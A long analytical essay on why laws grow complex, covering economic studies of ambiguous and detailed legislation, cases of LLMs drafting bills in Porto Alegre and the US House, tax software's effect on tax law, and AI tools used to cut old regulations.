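The chance of discovery depends on the civil service, because officials have to put a reform into practice before anyone can judge it, and they work more slowly when they have too many laws to apply. In a country where the chance is 80%, politicians gain nothing by passing useless laws. If governments then start to fall every year, politicians face voters sooner and the chance might drop to 60%. Some incompetent politicians then start to pass useless laws. Those laws slow the officials down, which can keep the chance below 71% even after politics becomes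 stable again. Voters will come to trust new laws less, so fewer incompetent politicians will pass useless ones, but some still will.

Gratton and colleagues use this to explain why a temporary shock could do lasting damage. Their evidence comes from Italy, where corruption investigations destroyed the main governing parties in the early 1990s. After that instability, poor-quality legislation increased significantly and the bureaucracy became less efficient. Michelacci, one of the four economists, told the American Economic Association that politicians now behave as if they were always campaigning, and pass laws to look as if they are fixing problems.

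The Italian record fits the model but is not a strong test of it. It is mainly a comparison of one country before and after a crisis, and in the 1990s Italy also changed its electoral system and prepared to join the euro. Either could have affected both the number of laws and the work of officials.

The model also suggests that clear drafting has limits, because its voters are waiting to see what a law achieves, and they cannot learn that from even a well-written statute. Clear text would help if it let journalists or opposition parties predict a law's effects earlier, or let officials carry out the law faster.

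### What ambiguous laws cost

Three of the same economists later worked with Tommaso Giommoni to estimate the cost of bad drafting. *The Economic Costs of Ambiguous Laws* (Giommoni, Guiso and colleagues, 2026) examines the full corpus of Italian legislation and how judges applied it. It measures legal uncertainty by the probability that the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for ordinary cases, disagreed with the lower courts. Unlike a readability score, this measure captures interpretive disagreement, the extent to which trained readers of the same rule reach different results on the same case.

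Disagreement was more likely in cases involving poorly drafted laws. It also varied systematically between courts, so two similar firms could face different levels of uncertainty because of where they were.

Giommoni and colleagues studied whether this uncertainty harms firms by using a reform that merged courts and so moved some firms to a new one. They compared firms moved to less predictable courts with firms moved to more predictable ones. Simply comparing regions could mislead, because courts in poor regions might be unpredictable for the same reasons that the regions are poor. Firms facing greater uncertainty invested less and grew more slowly, and because they hadn't chosen their new courts, uncertainty is a plausible cause.

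Giommoni and colleagues estimate that Italy's GDP would be about 5% higher if its laws were as clearly drafted as its Constitution. The business newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, in *So Italy loses almost 110 billion euro a year*, puts the loss at almost €110 billion a year. The standard is demanding but realistic, since about a quarter of Italian laws already meet it. An earlier version of the paper, Giommoni and colleagues (2025), attributed two-thirds of the loss to the previous 20 years.

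The court reform gives fairly strong evidence that uncertainty reduces investment, although merging courts can also change how long cases take and how far firms have to travel. The evidence that bad drafting causes uncertainty is weaker, because legislators may write their worst laws on the hardest subjects, where judges would disagree anyway. The 5% figure depends on both claims, and on extending the results for firms to a whole economy in which every badly drafted law has improved, so its direction is more believable than its size.

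A study from South Korea supports the claim that legal uncertainty causes economic harm. Lee, Schoenherr and Starmans (2026), in *The Economics of Legal Uncertainty*, used the random assignment of bankruptcy cases and the rotation of judges between courts to measure legal uncertainty in each court over time. Higher uncertainty led to smaller credit markets, mainly because risky firms borrowed less. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than most in the field. But the uncertainty came from differences between judges, so the study does not show that clearer statutes would have reduced it.

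### The case for detail

When ambiguity in a law causes problems, more detailed law may reduce them. A police officer who enforces a "reasonable speed" rule can fine one driver and wave through another going just as fast, and it would be hard to prove that he was unfair. If the statute sets a limit of 50 kilometres an hour, with a fixed fine for each 10 kilometres over it, the driver can check her own fine, a court can correct it, and a newspaper can compare how the police treat different neighbourhoods. The detail limits the officer's discretion, which makes him easier to hold to account. Voters also know whom to blame for a bad limit, because the legislature chose the number.

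The same reasoning applies to agencies that grant licences or pay benefits. A detailed statute takes a legislator longer to read than a vague one, but it leaves the agency less room to depart from what she voted for. Someone who cares about accountability might therefore accept a good deal of complexity.

Detailed rules control an official only if somebody can check his decisions against them. If working out the correct fine takes an expert two days, few drivers will contest one. Detailed rules can also overlap or conflict, which lets the official regain discretion by choosing which to apply. People also have to learn the rules before they can follow them. If only well-advised drivers know about an exception, it restrains the police but doesn't help other drivers.

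Some evidence from the United States suggests that detailed law can help the economy. Ash, Morelli and Vannoni (2025), in *More Laws, More Growth?*, used software to measure how much law each US state passed on each topic between 1965 and 2012. They found that more legislation caused faster economic growth. Morelli also co-wrote both Italian studies.

A simple correlation would not have shown this, because growth may lead states to pass more laws. Ash and colleagues used a shift-share design, which predicts each state's legislation from what happens elsewhere. Suppose transport once made up 20% of one state's laws and 5% of another's. If the remaining states start passing many more transport laws, the method predicts an increase four times as large in the first state as in the second. Growth that follows the predicted increases is less likely to have caused the laws. The method can still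 go wrong if something in the national economy both prompts transport laws and favours states that depend on transport.

Ash and colleagues argue that more complete laws increase growth by protecting investment. A haulage company might hesitate to buy quiet electric lorries for night deliveries if the statute lets an agency decide later whether they may enter the city. It will be more willing if the law already allows any lorry below a certain noise level. Ash and colleagues found that the growth effect came from contingent clauses, which state what happens under particular conditions. King's College London's *Does more law equal more growth?* reports that the effect was also larger in states whose law had been less complete, in states with more economic uncertainty, and in industries that depend on investments tailored to one business partner. Laws on economic matters helped more than laws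 on social matters.

The method probably picks out unusually good laws. As Ash and colleagues (2022) explain in an earlier version, a law that other states have published is easy to copy, and legislators can ignore the ones that don't suit them. The result therefore applies best to laws that a state borrows after others have tried them, and is much less informative about laws that politicians pass for show. In a VoxEU article, the three economists say that the finding is probably specific to US states, where agencies are comparatively good, and that more detail elsewhere might only make laws excessively complex.

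The American and Italian results can be reconciled. In both, firms invest more when they can predict how officials and courts will treat them. Added clauses make the law longer, but they make that treatment easier to predict if they settle open questions and harder if they contradict older clauses. Drafters may be tempted to put the conditions of a contingent clause in the middle of a sentence, but the reading experiments suggest that the clause would be easier to follow if each condition had its own sentence. Legislators would still have to check every condition before the vote, so this would not save them much work.

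## How AI is used to draft bills and regulations

An LLM can now do part of the work at almost every stage a bill goes through before a legislature votes on it. Whether anyone understands the finished law depends largely on who reads what the LLM writes. Legislatures already employ people to read drafts, but they hired them when every page took a human some time to write.

### From a policy idea to a vote

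Suppose a member of the US House of Representatives wants the government to help drivers buy speed limiters, devices that stop a car from going faster than the limit. Her staff would first find out what the law already provides and whether any state has tried something similar. LLMs can help with this research. McQue's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* describes how Monique Priestley, a Vermont state representative, used them to see how other states protect the personal data they hold. That led her to contact the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and then to introduce a bill based on California's approach.

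Priestley took her findings to people who knew the subject, but no rule requires staffers to do the same. Congressional staff know that chatbots occasionally make up bills, according to *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026), a Washington Post story that The Philadelphia Inquirer republished. If a staffer misses an error like that, it goes into the instructions for the bill. A lawyer who later checks the text against those instructions may not catch the error, because the two match.

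The risk is greater where the law is hard to find. In Jamaica Gleaner's *Drafting law in the age of AI* (2026), Michelle Daley, president of the Commonwealth Association of Legislative Counsel, explains that many Caribbean laws are not online in any one place. An AI system asked about them has to work from news stories that mention the legislation. The Caribbean also has too few drafters, so AI may be least reliable in the places that most need help with drafting.

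Once the research is done, a staffer traditionally sends instructions to the House Office of the Legislative Counsel, whose nonpartisan lawyers question her about the policy and then write the first draft. She can now ask a chatbot for a complete bill and send the lawyers that instead. Outside groups that want a law passed can do the same.

The office's lawyers don't necessarily review what they receive. In *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*, Burke (2025), who heads the office, told Congress about its first "formatting only" track, which lets a member's staff have their own text laid out as a bill without legal review. He explained that legislative proposals serve many legitimate goals and that not every client wants a full review. The track frees lawyers for the members who do want one, but it also means that a bill can look official before any legislative lawyer has considered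 what it does, leaving a committee to find the mistakes.

Committees and the full House change bills through amendments, often in large numbers. Burke cites the annual defence bill for 2025, which was 1,008 pages long when it left committee. Members then filed more than 1,387 amendments, the House adopted 338 of them, and the version that passed was 1,484 pages long. One Republican aide told Washington Post reporters that he uses Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, to write amendments to spending bills. Policy staff have told Priestley they worry that lobbyists could use AI to write amendments and get them to a committee chair without legislative counsel seeing them, though she knew of no case where this had happened.

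Every amendment also has to fit the law it changes. A bill might say only "in section 31, strike 'fourteen' and insert 'thirty'", and nobody can tell what that does without looking up section 31. If the drafter meant section 13, the bill will change the wrong deadline, and if nobody notices before the vote, correcting the error may take another Act. Software is well suited to catching such errors. In 2019 the House clerk's office was building an AI tool to compare bills with current law, and Roll Call's *Confused by Congress bills maybe AI can help* (2019) reports that legislative counsel already had access to it but had to check its output themselves. Such a tool can show a member that her bill changes the deadline for paying a fine, but not whether thirty days is a good idea.

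Most members will know the bill mainly from a summary, and AI can write that too. The office of Representative Keith Self built a tool that summarises bills, recommends floor strategies and drafts a regulatory impact statement for less than a dollar a run, according to the Committee on House Administration's *Chairman Steil Delivers Opening Remarks at Full Committee Hearing*. But when the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, tested six models on bill summaries over two years, less than 3% of the results met its standards, FedScoop reports. Some of those models were probably well out of date by the end of the trial. Still, a member who relies on an unchecked summary of an unchecked bill may be voting on something no person has read closely.

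### The water-meter law in Porto Alegre

In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, passed a law that ChatGPT had written. Ramiro Rosário, a councillor, wanted to stop the city's water department from charging property owners to replace stolen meters. Scottish Legal News' *Brazil* quotes his prompt, which stated that rule in one sentence. Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT* (2024) reports that ChatGPT returned eight articles and a written justification from the 289-character prompt.

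According to a document from the Porto Alegre city council (Câmara de Vereadores), the AI text entered the council's electronic system unaltered on 7 June 2023. That version of ChatGPT had a length limit, so the justification broke off before the end. Rosário missed this, but the council's legislative drafting section noticed it. On 21 June, Rosário's office sent a replacement, also written by AI.

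Several committees examined the bill, and the 36-member council passed it unanimously in October, according to Silicon UK's *Brazilian City Passes Law Drafted By ChatGPT*. It took effect on 23 November. Six days later, Rosário revealed that ChatGPT had drafted it, and some people objected. He told the Associated Press, in a story carried by The Independent, that the proposal would never have reached a vote if he had told his colleagues beforehand.

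The bill went through the ordinary review, and the drafting section found a real fault, which it could do without knowing where the text came from. But the councillors lost the chance to decide whether a bill written by ChatGPT needed a closer look than usual. That probably mattered little here, since a councillor can understand and judge a ban on charging for stolen meters in about a minute. It would matter far more for a long bill with dozens of exceptions, where reviewers have to choose which parts to read closely.

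Rosário argued in his defence that councillors often write bills by copying a similar law from another city, and that ChatGPT does much the same. He has a point, and American states also borrow heavily from each other's laws. But a councillor who copies a law from São Paulo can find out how it worked there and whether judges had trouble with it. ChatGPT blends many texts without naming them, so its draft has no track record to check.

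### The House Office of the Legislative Counsel

The most detailed accounts of the effects of AI drafting concern the House Office of the Legislative Counsel. In August 2026, Politico reported that staffers and outside groups were sending the office large amounts of poor AI-written text. Politico interviewed eight current and former officials who had dealt with the office, according to *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026). Four staffers involved in drafting also told Politico that AI use was becoming routine in the House.

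The office once had much more control over the process. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) describes how the office wrote tax law under Ward Hussey, its main tax drafter for much of the period after the Second World War. Members of Congress might first hold a "conceptual markup", a meeting to settle the policy without a bill in front of them. Hussey then questioned their staff closely about the consequences and alternatives before he and his colleague John Buckley wrote the text.

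In the mid-1990s the House's tax-writing committee began to require legislative language before a markup, and outside groups began supplying more of it. The text could then be written before the policy was settled. A chatbot takes this further, because a staffer can get a full draft from a vague idea without anyone asking her any questions.

The office was under pressure long before chatbots arrived. Burke's 2025 testimony gives these figures, with staffing as of the second session of each two-year Congress:

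| Congress | Years | Bills introduced in the House | Attorneys in the office | Their average experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 115th | 2017–18 | 7,401 | 47 | 15.5 years |
| 116th | 2019–20 | 9,067 | 53 | 12.8 years |
| 117th | 2021–22 | 9,709 | 59 | 12.3 years |
| 118th | 2023–24 | 10,564 | 68 | 11.4 years |

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so AI can't have caused the 31% rise in bills between the 115th and 117th Congresses. Hiring roughly kept up, with about 157 introduced bills per attorney in the 115th Congress and 155 in the 118th. The main change was in how long the attorneys had been doing the job.

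In the 118th Congress, the office prepared 21,484 amendments and 30,494 bills, almost three for every bill that members introduced. In the first 60 days of the next Congress, in early 2025, it received 5,623 requests for legislation, 72% more than in the same period two years earlier, while the number of bills introduced rose by 39%.

Burke did not attribute the jump in requests to AI. A new president had just taken office with his party in control of both chambers, which gives members more reason to write bills. *BPCA FY27 Leg Branch House Appropriations Requests*, a funding request from the advocacy group BPC Action, points to another source of pressure, the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision. After that ruling, judges no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. BPC Action argues that Congress must therefore spell out more clearly what it intends and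 which powers it is giving to agencies, which takes more drafting.

Stan reports that Burke updated the staffing figures in testimony in March 2026. The office had 78 attorneys and 23 support staff in the first session of the current Congress. It had 59% more attorneys than in the 116th Congress, but their average experience had fallen by 22%, and 58% of them had served for less than ten years. The earlier average was 14.4 years (U.S. House of Representatives, 2024), so the average is now about 11 years.

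The attorneys have about a quarter more combined experience than the smaller group did, because there are many more of them. But that combined experience can't easily make up for what a new lawyer on the tax team lacks. Burke describes a "training bottleneck" in which the experts who draft in an area of law also have to train the newcomers. If AI drafts take up the experts' time, the newcomers will learn more slowly.

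### What goes wrong in an AI draft

Wade Ballou, who ran the office from 2016 to 2024, told Politico that drafters have to decide whether a benefit should be a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant, and that AI will miss such nuances.

The speed-limiter bill shows why this matters. Suppose a staffer asks a chatbot for "a $1,000 benefit for drivers who install a speed limiter". For a driver who pays tax at 22% on the last part of her income, this could mean any of the following:

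- A tax credit would take $1,000 off her tax bill. If she owed less than that, she would lose the rest unless the bill made the credit refundable.
- A deduction would take $1,000 off her taxable income, which would save her $220.
- An exclusion would help her if her employer paid for the device. She would not have to count the $1,000 as income, which would again save her $220.
- A grant would pay her $1,000 whatever tax she owed, but Congress would have to provide the money and choose an agency to handle the applications.

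A chatbot that picks the deduction can write it in short, clear sentences that give the bill a good readability score, even though the member may have promised her voters $1,000. Proofreading would not reveal the problem, because the text contains no error. Counsel would have to ask the staffer what she wanted, and she might discover that nobody had decided. She could get the same question from a better model, but no model can infer a decision from the prompt if nobody has made one.

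Other faults are easier to see. Raw Story's *Insider warns Congress flooded with 'absolutely terrifying' legislation written by AI* (2026) describes a staffer's warning about errors and citations that will not survive scrutiny. A wrong citation is a bigger problem in a statute than in a memo because it can make the statute change the wrong provision. Ari Hershowitz, a lawyer and technologist who has worked with the office, told Politico that using AI without checks is a guaranteed way to introduce "thousands of bugs into our legal system". That is a prediction, and neither he nor Politico points to a federal statute with such a bug.

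In the best-known slip, the office of Representative Anna Paulina Luna submitted an amendment to the annual defence bill in June 2026 with a public description that contained a timestamp and the words "Claude responded". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1641* records that the stray text was in this summary, although some coverage treated the amendment itself as AI-written. The slip did not change any law. Luna said that her staff had used AI to correct a draft and had not edited the result. The case is good evidence that a congressional office can publish AI output without proofreading it, but it doesn't show whether the amendment was any good.

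### Whether AI drafts take longer to fix than to write

The most widely repeated claim about the office is that its lawyers spend more time fixing AI drafts than they would need to write the bills themselves. Stan's headline states this as fact, but the claim comes from one person who has advised the office on the technology and spoke to Politico anonymously. That person was in a position to know and may well be right, though neither the office nor Politico has published any record of the hours.

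A lawyer who starts from a conversation about speed limiters knows which choices the member has made. If she starts from a ten-page AI draft instead, she has to work out which definitions and exceptions the member wanted and which the chatbot added. She may have to question the staffer about all of them, including some the staffer has never noticed.

Even if the claim is true, the House as a whole could still be saving time. Suppose a staffer needs five hours to write careful instructions and a lawyer needs six to turn them into a bill. If the staffer instead spends ten minutes with a chatbot and the lawyer spends eight hours repairing the result, the total falls from eleven hours to just over eight. But some of the work has moved from the staffer to the lawyer, who is harder to replace. A lawyer who needs eight hours for each bill instead of six can finish only three-quarters as many.

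The five hours of preparation, which this invented example counts only as time spent, may also be the most useful part of the process. Burke describes teaching as one of the office's historical roles. Its lawyers teach staff to understand and explain legislation, mainly through joint drafting sessions, so that staff can tell members whether a bill will do what they want. He warned in 2025 that the workload already left too little time for these sessions. A staffer can explain the choice between credits and grants to her boss after spending an afternoon arguing about it, but she may be unable to if she pasted in a chatbot's draft, even after counsel have corrected every error in it.

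Daniel Schuman, who directs the American Governance Institute, told Politico that AI is "not capable of drafting legislation that you would want to enact into law". The evidence supports a narrower claim, because the complaints are about staffers who hand over text they have not thought through, and the reports don't specify which models the staffers used or what they asked for. A drafter who used an LLM to list the unsettled questions in a proposal might get a much better result. TaxProf Blog similarly suggests that using a tool to go back and forth between policy and text could restore some of the expertise Congress has lost.

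AI should also be compared with less experienced drafters than Ward Hussey. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told McQue that interns about 20 years old write a lot of legislation and that AI might improve on some of them, though he added that more senior staff, and eventually the members, vet those first drafts. South Dakota's state senators have no full-time staff. One of them, Amber Hulse, told The Washington Post that she uses AI for almost everything, including writing legislation. Without AI, she may end up with a worse draft or no bill.

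Calo's reassurance depends on those later readers having enough time. House guidance bars staff from using AI to finalise legislation, so in principle a person has the last word. But nobody The Washington Post asked knew of the House or Senate formally disciplining anyone for breaking the AI rules. Even a person who followed the guidance could understand very little of what she approved if she had 40 AI drafts to approve before Friday.

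### Plans in the United Arab Emirates and the US Department of Transportation

Governments are also planning to use AI to draft laws. The United Arab Emirates announced in April 2025 that AI would help write its laws and suggest changes to existing ones, and it created a Regulatory Intelligence Office to run the system. Officials predicted that this would make lawmaking up to 70% faster. That figure was a target, so it does not show that lawmaking has sped up by that much or that AI wrote any law now in force.

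The effect of making laws much faster would depend on which step was shortened. If AI sped up finding and comparing existing laws, officials could still spend as long as before deciding what a new law should do. Shorter review, however, would mean that fewer people understood the law when it took effect. The Emirates' federal legislature is mainly advisory, so most of the checking would fall to the government that wants the laws sooner.

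McQue describes a reported plan by the Trump administration in the United States to use Google's Gemini to draft federal transportation regulations, but does not identify any regulation that Gemini wrote. When the plan became public in 2026, Virginia had already ordered its agencies to use another company's AI to find existing rules to cut, rather than to draft new ones.

A federal regulation goes through different checks from a bill. The White House reviews the most important regulations. The agency then usually has to publish the proposal, invite public comments and consider them before issuing the final rule. People who object can then challenge the rule in court. Legislative counsel have no part in this process, so they would not see a speed-limit formula that Gemini had written.

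Public comment is the stage where outsiders are most likely to find a mistake in a proposed rule. A haulage company, for example, may know that the device required by a rule on speed limiters doesn't fit half its lorries. Calo worries that AI-written comments will flood the process. Officials who can't tell which comments come from people with something at stake may start to ignore them all, and an agency could then miss the haulage company's comment on a rule that AI drafted.

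### How many parliaments use AI, and how well it drafts

The broadest figure on adoption comes from the Inter-Parliamentary Union, the global organisation of national parliaments. Preliminary data for its *World e-Parliament Report 2026* show that 88% of parliaments report using AI, according to *From Shadow to Institutional AI* (Rey, 2026). The figure covers AI use in general, so it could include parliaments that use AI only to transcribe speeches, and it does not show how many use it to draft laws.

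The figure could also miss drafting that parliaments don't know about. A report from a meeting of officials from 23 parliaments, described by the political scientist Rey, discusses "shadow AI", meaning AI tools that members and staff use without approval. Porto Alegre's council would have had no reason to count its water-meter law until Rosário revealed how he had written it.

None of these cases compares AI drafting with human drafting under the same conditions. Porto Alegre had one bill and no human version of it. The House officials describe the drafts that reach them, and the bad ones are more memorable than those that needed only light editing. Beutel and Nicewick's *The Potential Role of AI in Legislative Research and Drafting* describes a pilot at George Mason University that applied an AI model to a Senate bill and put the analysis online. Beutel and Nicewick were troubled that the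 model's output had no caveats, and they asked whether AI could learn to discuss what it doesn't know. But a model's analysis of an existing bill is poor evidence of how well it would write a new one.

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told McQue that trained people and LLMs could both look for errors in the same draft laws, and researchers could compare the results. This would test how well AI reviews drafts. To test how well it writes them, researchers could give the same policy instructions to three groups: experienced counsel, staffers with an LLM, and counsel with an LLM. Other lawyers would then correct the drafts without knowing who had written them. The researchers would need to count everyone's hours, including time spent on corrections, because the dispute in the House is partly about who does the work. They should also ask each staffer to explain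 what her bill does, because even a flawless draft is little help to a legislator if nobody in her office understands it.

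## Whether cheaper drafting and reading make law more complex

Better tests of how well AI drafts a single bill would not show whether legislatures write more complicated law once drafting takes little effort and readers have software to help them. The closest precedent is US income tax, where software now does calculations that people used to do by hand.

### What tax software did to tax law

Zelenak (2010), in *Complex Tax Legislation in the TurboTax Era*, argues that the burden of arithmetic used to restrain Congress. When people filled in their returns with pencil and paper, Congress avoided rules that would have required millions of them to do long calculations, because they would have complained about the work or the cost of hiring someone to do it. Software removed that pressure. The share of individual returns produced by computer rose from 13% for 1987 to 67% for 1997 and 89% for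 2006.

His main example is the alternative minimum tax (AMT). Congress created a minimum tax in 1969 to catch rich people who used deductions and credits to pay very little. Under the later version, a taxpayer works out her ordinary tax and then a second tax, which has its own rates and exemption and disallows many deductions. If the second is higher, she also pays the difference. If her ordinary tax is $30,000 and the second is $33,000, she owes $33,000 in total, and she has to do both calculations to find that out.

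About 20,000 people owed the minimum tax in 1970. The number rose from 1.3 million in 2001 to 4.1 million in 2007, mainly because Congress cut the ordinary tax without cutting the alternative minimum tax (AMT) to match. By 2007, 47% of taxpayers with incomes between $200,000 and $500,000 owed the AMT, but only 37% of those with incomes above $1 million did.

The other example is the phase-out, which shrinks a tax benefit as income rises. A couple in the 25% tax bracket who earned another $1,000 might expect to keep $750. If their income was in the range where the child tax credit phased out, they also lost $50 of the credit and kept only $700. Their real tax rate on the extra $1,000 was 30%, which appeared in no official rate table. Phase-outs were rare before the 1980s, but by 1998 congressional tax staff counted 18 of them. Phase-outs affected more than 70 million of the 138 million returns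 for 2006.

Software gets these sums right, but Zelenak objects that it turns the tax system into a black box. A taxpayer who sees only the total, like the driver who sees only an electronic speed limit sign, can't judge whether the rules are fair. She also can't plan, because she may borrow to get a deduction and learn months later that the AMT disallows it.

### Whether the software caused the complexity

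Zelenak concedes that it would probably be impossible to prove that software caused any of this. The timing only partly fits that explanation. Congress passed one phase-out in 1954 and another in 1975, and it added major ones in 1986, when computers produced about one return in eight. But it passed the most new phase-outs in 1997, when computers produced two-thirds of returns.

Congress also had reasons for these rules that were unrelated to computers. Phase-outs limited the cost of new credits, and some raised taxes on higher earners without changing the official rates. The AMT's growth after 2001 didn't require a complicated new rule, because Congress only had to leave an old one unchanged.

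A footnote in the essay compares phase-outs with two other kinds of tax rule. One allows a deduction only for spending above a certain percentage of income, and the other phases a benefit in as income rises. Both are about as hard to compute as phase-outs, so software should have encouraged them too, but only phase-outs multiplied. Zelenak argues that the other two were poorly suited to hiding tax increases or limiting who got a benefit. This suggests that software removed an obstacle to complicated rules, and politics determined which ones were enacted. Politics can also remove such rules, as in 2017, when Congress freed most AMT payers from the tax even though almost everyone used software.

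Some people involved in writing tax law believed that software made complexity easier to accept. According to a blog post from the Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group, a staffer on the House tax committee was asked why people would put up with an especially complex measure and replied, "Turbo Tax." The post also cites the economist Amy Finkelstein, who found that electronic payment made road tolls up to 40% higher than they would otherwise have been, because drivers didn't know how much they were paying. This supports the idea that officials charge more when people are less aware of the payment, but it is weaker evidence about complexity, because a toll is a simple charge.

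Easier calculation can also make rules better. The US tax agency used to let people calculate loan interest with a rough shortcut, the "Rule of 78s". It withdrew the shortcut for most purposes in 1983, a year after Hewlett-Packard released the first mass-market handheld financial calculator. The replacement was harder to compute but more accurate. Zelenak looked for tax reforms that software had made worthwhile in the same way and found no convincing example.

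### A model of when lawmakers add a provision

A simple model shows how cheaper drafting and cheaper reading could interact. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Lawmakers add a provision when

B > D + sR

where B is the political benefit to them, D is the cost of drafting the provision, R is the total cost to everyone who has to read and apply it, and s is the share of R that lawmakers feel, for example through complaints.

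Suppose various groups want six exceptions to a speeding law, which would bring lawmakers political benefits worth $100,000, $50,000, $40,000, $25,000, $20,000 and $10,000. Each exception costs $20,000 to draft and $400,000 to read, but lawmakers take into account only a tenth of the reading cost. An exception must therefore be worth more than $60,000 to them, so they add only the first. The table shows what happens if AI cuts the drafting cost, the reading cost, or both by three quarters.

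| Situation | Benefit needed | Exceptions added | Total reading cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $60,000 | 1 | $400,000 |
| Cheaper drafting only | $45,000 | 2 | $800,000 |
| Cheaper reading only | $30,000 | 3 | $300,000 |
| Both cheaper | $15,000 | 5 | $500,000 |

When drafting and reading both become easier, each exception takes a quarter as much effort to read, but there are five times as many, so readers as a group end up worse off. Tax software belongs in the third row, because it helped taxpayers but not drafters. In that row, readers save money overall, even though the law has three times as many exceptions. A judge or legislator who checks the law without AI is worse off in every row after the first, because she has more exceptions to read and each takes as much effort as before.

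The number of exceptions depends heavily on the share of readers' costs that lawmakers take into account. If that share rose to 30% after AI cut drafting and reading costs, an exception would need a benefit above $35,000 to be included, and only three would qualify.

The model leaves out the cost of reaching agreement. If lawmakers also had to spend $100,000 worth of effort bargaining over each exception, none of the six would get into the law, with or without AI. The security technologist Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders similarly write in Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Law Isn’t Necessarily a Terrible Idea* that drafting rarely holds up a new law, because amending it, trading favours and reaching agreement take much longer. Cheaper drafting should therefore matter most for provisions that nobody contests.

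### The demand for complicated laws

An earlier essay by the same pair, Schneier on Security's *AI Will Write Complex Laws* (2025), predicts that lawmakers will use AI to write the complex laws they already have political reasons to want. When the president is from the other party, the majority in Congress has a reason to write detailed laws that leave agencies little discretion. Congress also passes so few major bills that members and lobbyists try to fit everything they want into each one. Since the *Loper Bright* decision, Congress has also had to spell out more of what it once left to agencies.

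Legislators often lack the staff to write laws like that. Schneier and Sanders think one AI tool could help an office as much as several extra staff, at far lower cost and on far more subjects. In a later essay, they imagine AI writing rules for thousands of special cases and warn of "microlegislation", the political scientist Amy McKay's term for loopholes that readers may not notice until they take effect. The same tools could make laws clearer, for instance by flagging a disaster that a bill leaves out of one list but includes in all the others.

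The 2025 essay relies on two studies that it doesn't name. Its account of divided government matches Shaffer's *Power in Text* (2020). Earlier studies had covered mainly famous laws, because people had to read them. Farhang and Yaver, for example, coded some 24,000 pages from 366 major laws by hand for *Divided Government and the Fragmentation of American Law* (2016). Shaffer instead used software to find the agencies, committees and officials named in each federal law, and to record which of them the law involves in the same decisions. The measure treats a law as more complex the more such ties each body has on average. A speeding law that made the transport agency consult the police and report to a committee would score higher than one that let the agency act alone.

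Shaffer's main analysis covers 4,296 texts from 1993 to 2014. Shaffer counted a law as important if a yearly review of Congress mentioned it, and about 18% of the laws were. Important laws were about 65% more complex when the president's party did not control both chambers. The gap was still more than 50% after Shaffer controlled for factors such as the policy area and the sponsor's politics. Other laws showed no clear gap. Schneier and Sanders correctly give the 65% figure for important laws but leave out the result for other laws.

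Shaffer attributes the result for everyday laws to the work of designing a complicated arrangement of agencies. Lawmakers have to research the existing rules and consult the people involved, and they do this only on issues their constituents care about. If AI greatly reduces this work, the gap might spread to everyday laws. Researchers could look for this by scoring laws passed since LLMs became common, but the score doesn't measure how hard a law is to read, so a tangled formula that a single agency applies would score zero.

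The other study is probably *Copy and Paste Lawmaking* (Hansen, Jansa and Gray, 2018). It covers bills on 12 policies that spread across the 50 states between 1982 and 2014, and measures copying by cosine similarity, which compares how often each word appears in two texts. The score runs from 0 when the texts share no words to 1 when they use the same words in the same proportions. Less professional legislatures copied more from states that had acted earlier, most likely because they lacked money for staff.

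Schneier and Sanders use this to argue that legislators without enough help turn to lobbyists, but the study's abstract describes copying from other states. Jansa and Garrett's work on two other policies supports the argument better. LSE (2015) reports that state legislators working on those policies tended to start from interest groups' model bills instead of other states' laws. Jansa told Route Fifty (2022) that copied laws on vaping, bullying and organ donation were about 12% less successful, although having the law still brought most of the benefit.

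These studies of copying explain why an understaffed legislator would want AI, but they do not show that she wants complicated laws. Copying a law already takes little effort. With AI, she could adapt the borrowed law to her own state, which might make it work better. But a haulage company operating in 20 states would then have to read 20 different texts instead of 20 near-copies. Ryan Calo, a law professor, told McQue that he expects the opposite, because LLMs learn from existing laws and may push drafters to conform to past practice.

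### Using AI to remove old rules

AI also makes it easier to find rules that nobody needs. Ho and colleagues give the most detailed account of three attempts to do this, in Ohio, Virginia and San Francisco. They built the San Francisco tool, so they have an interest in how the comparison turns out.

Ohio used RegExplorer, a tool from the consulting firm Deloitte that predates modern LLMs and works by matching keywords, grouping similar sections and mapping citations. The state's lieutenant governor, Jon Husted, credited it with helping to remove 2.2 million words and nearly 900 rules. Almost all the deleted words came from university policies and from building and fire codes, which universities and the state already published elsewhere. Of the roughly 930 rules that Ohio had rescinded by its 2024 report, 517 governed instant lottery games that no longer existed, and 179 were duplicate horse-racing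 rules.

That is three-quarters of the total, and Ohio probably didn't need AI to find them. The Lottery Commission, which helped with the search, presumably knew which games it had stopped selling. Removing duplicates spares readers from wondering which copy to trust, but it didn't make the building codes themselves any shorter. The same software, RegExplorer, may have produced a smaller but more useful result in 2019, when the US health department used it on its own regulations and found about 300 broken citations. Repairing a citation barely changes the word count, but it helps readers find the provision cited.

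Virginia made large cuts to its regulations and guidance, mostly without AI. In 2022 Governor Glenn Youngkin ordered a 25% reduction in regulatory requirements, and staff at 66 agencies spent three years reviewing their rules by hand. The state says they streamlined about 35% of regulations, cut more than 49% of the text of guidance documents and saved an estimated $1.4 billion a year. Vulcan Technologies, a start-up, began an AI pilot there in 2025, by which time the manual review had essentially reached the target. Vulcan's method is not public and no independent auditor has checked it, so the Virginia totals are not evidence of what its AI can do.

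Accounts of Vulcan's other clients conflict. McQue reports that, according to the company, the US Department of Education and a South Carolina political group named DOGESC also use its tools. A comment under the article, signed by Vulcan's chief executive, Tanner Jones, denies that it works with either and says that nobody contacted the company. McQue writes that Vulcan did not respond to a request for comment. The three claims stand as follows:

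- **Virginia:** Jones does not dispute this contract, and Ho and colleagues also describe it.
- **DOGESC:** The group said only that it had talked to Vulcan about using the software, which is consistent with the denial.
- **Department of Education:** McQue attributes this claim to the company, and its chief executive now contradicts it, so it remains unconfirmed.

### San Francisco's reporting requirements

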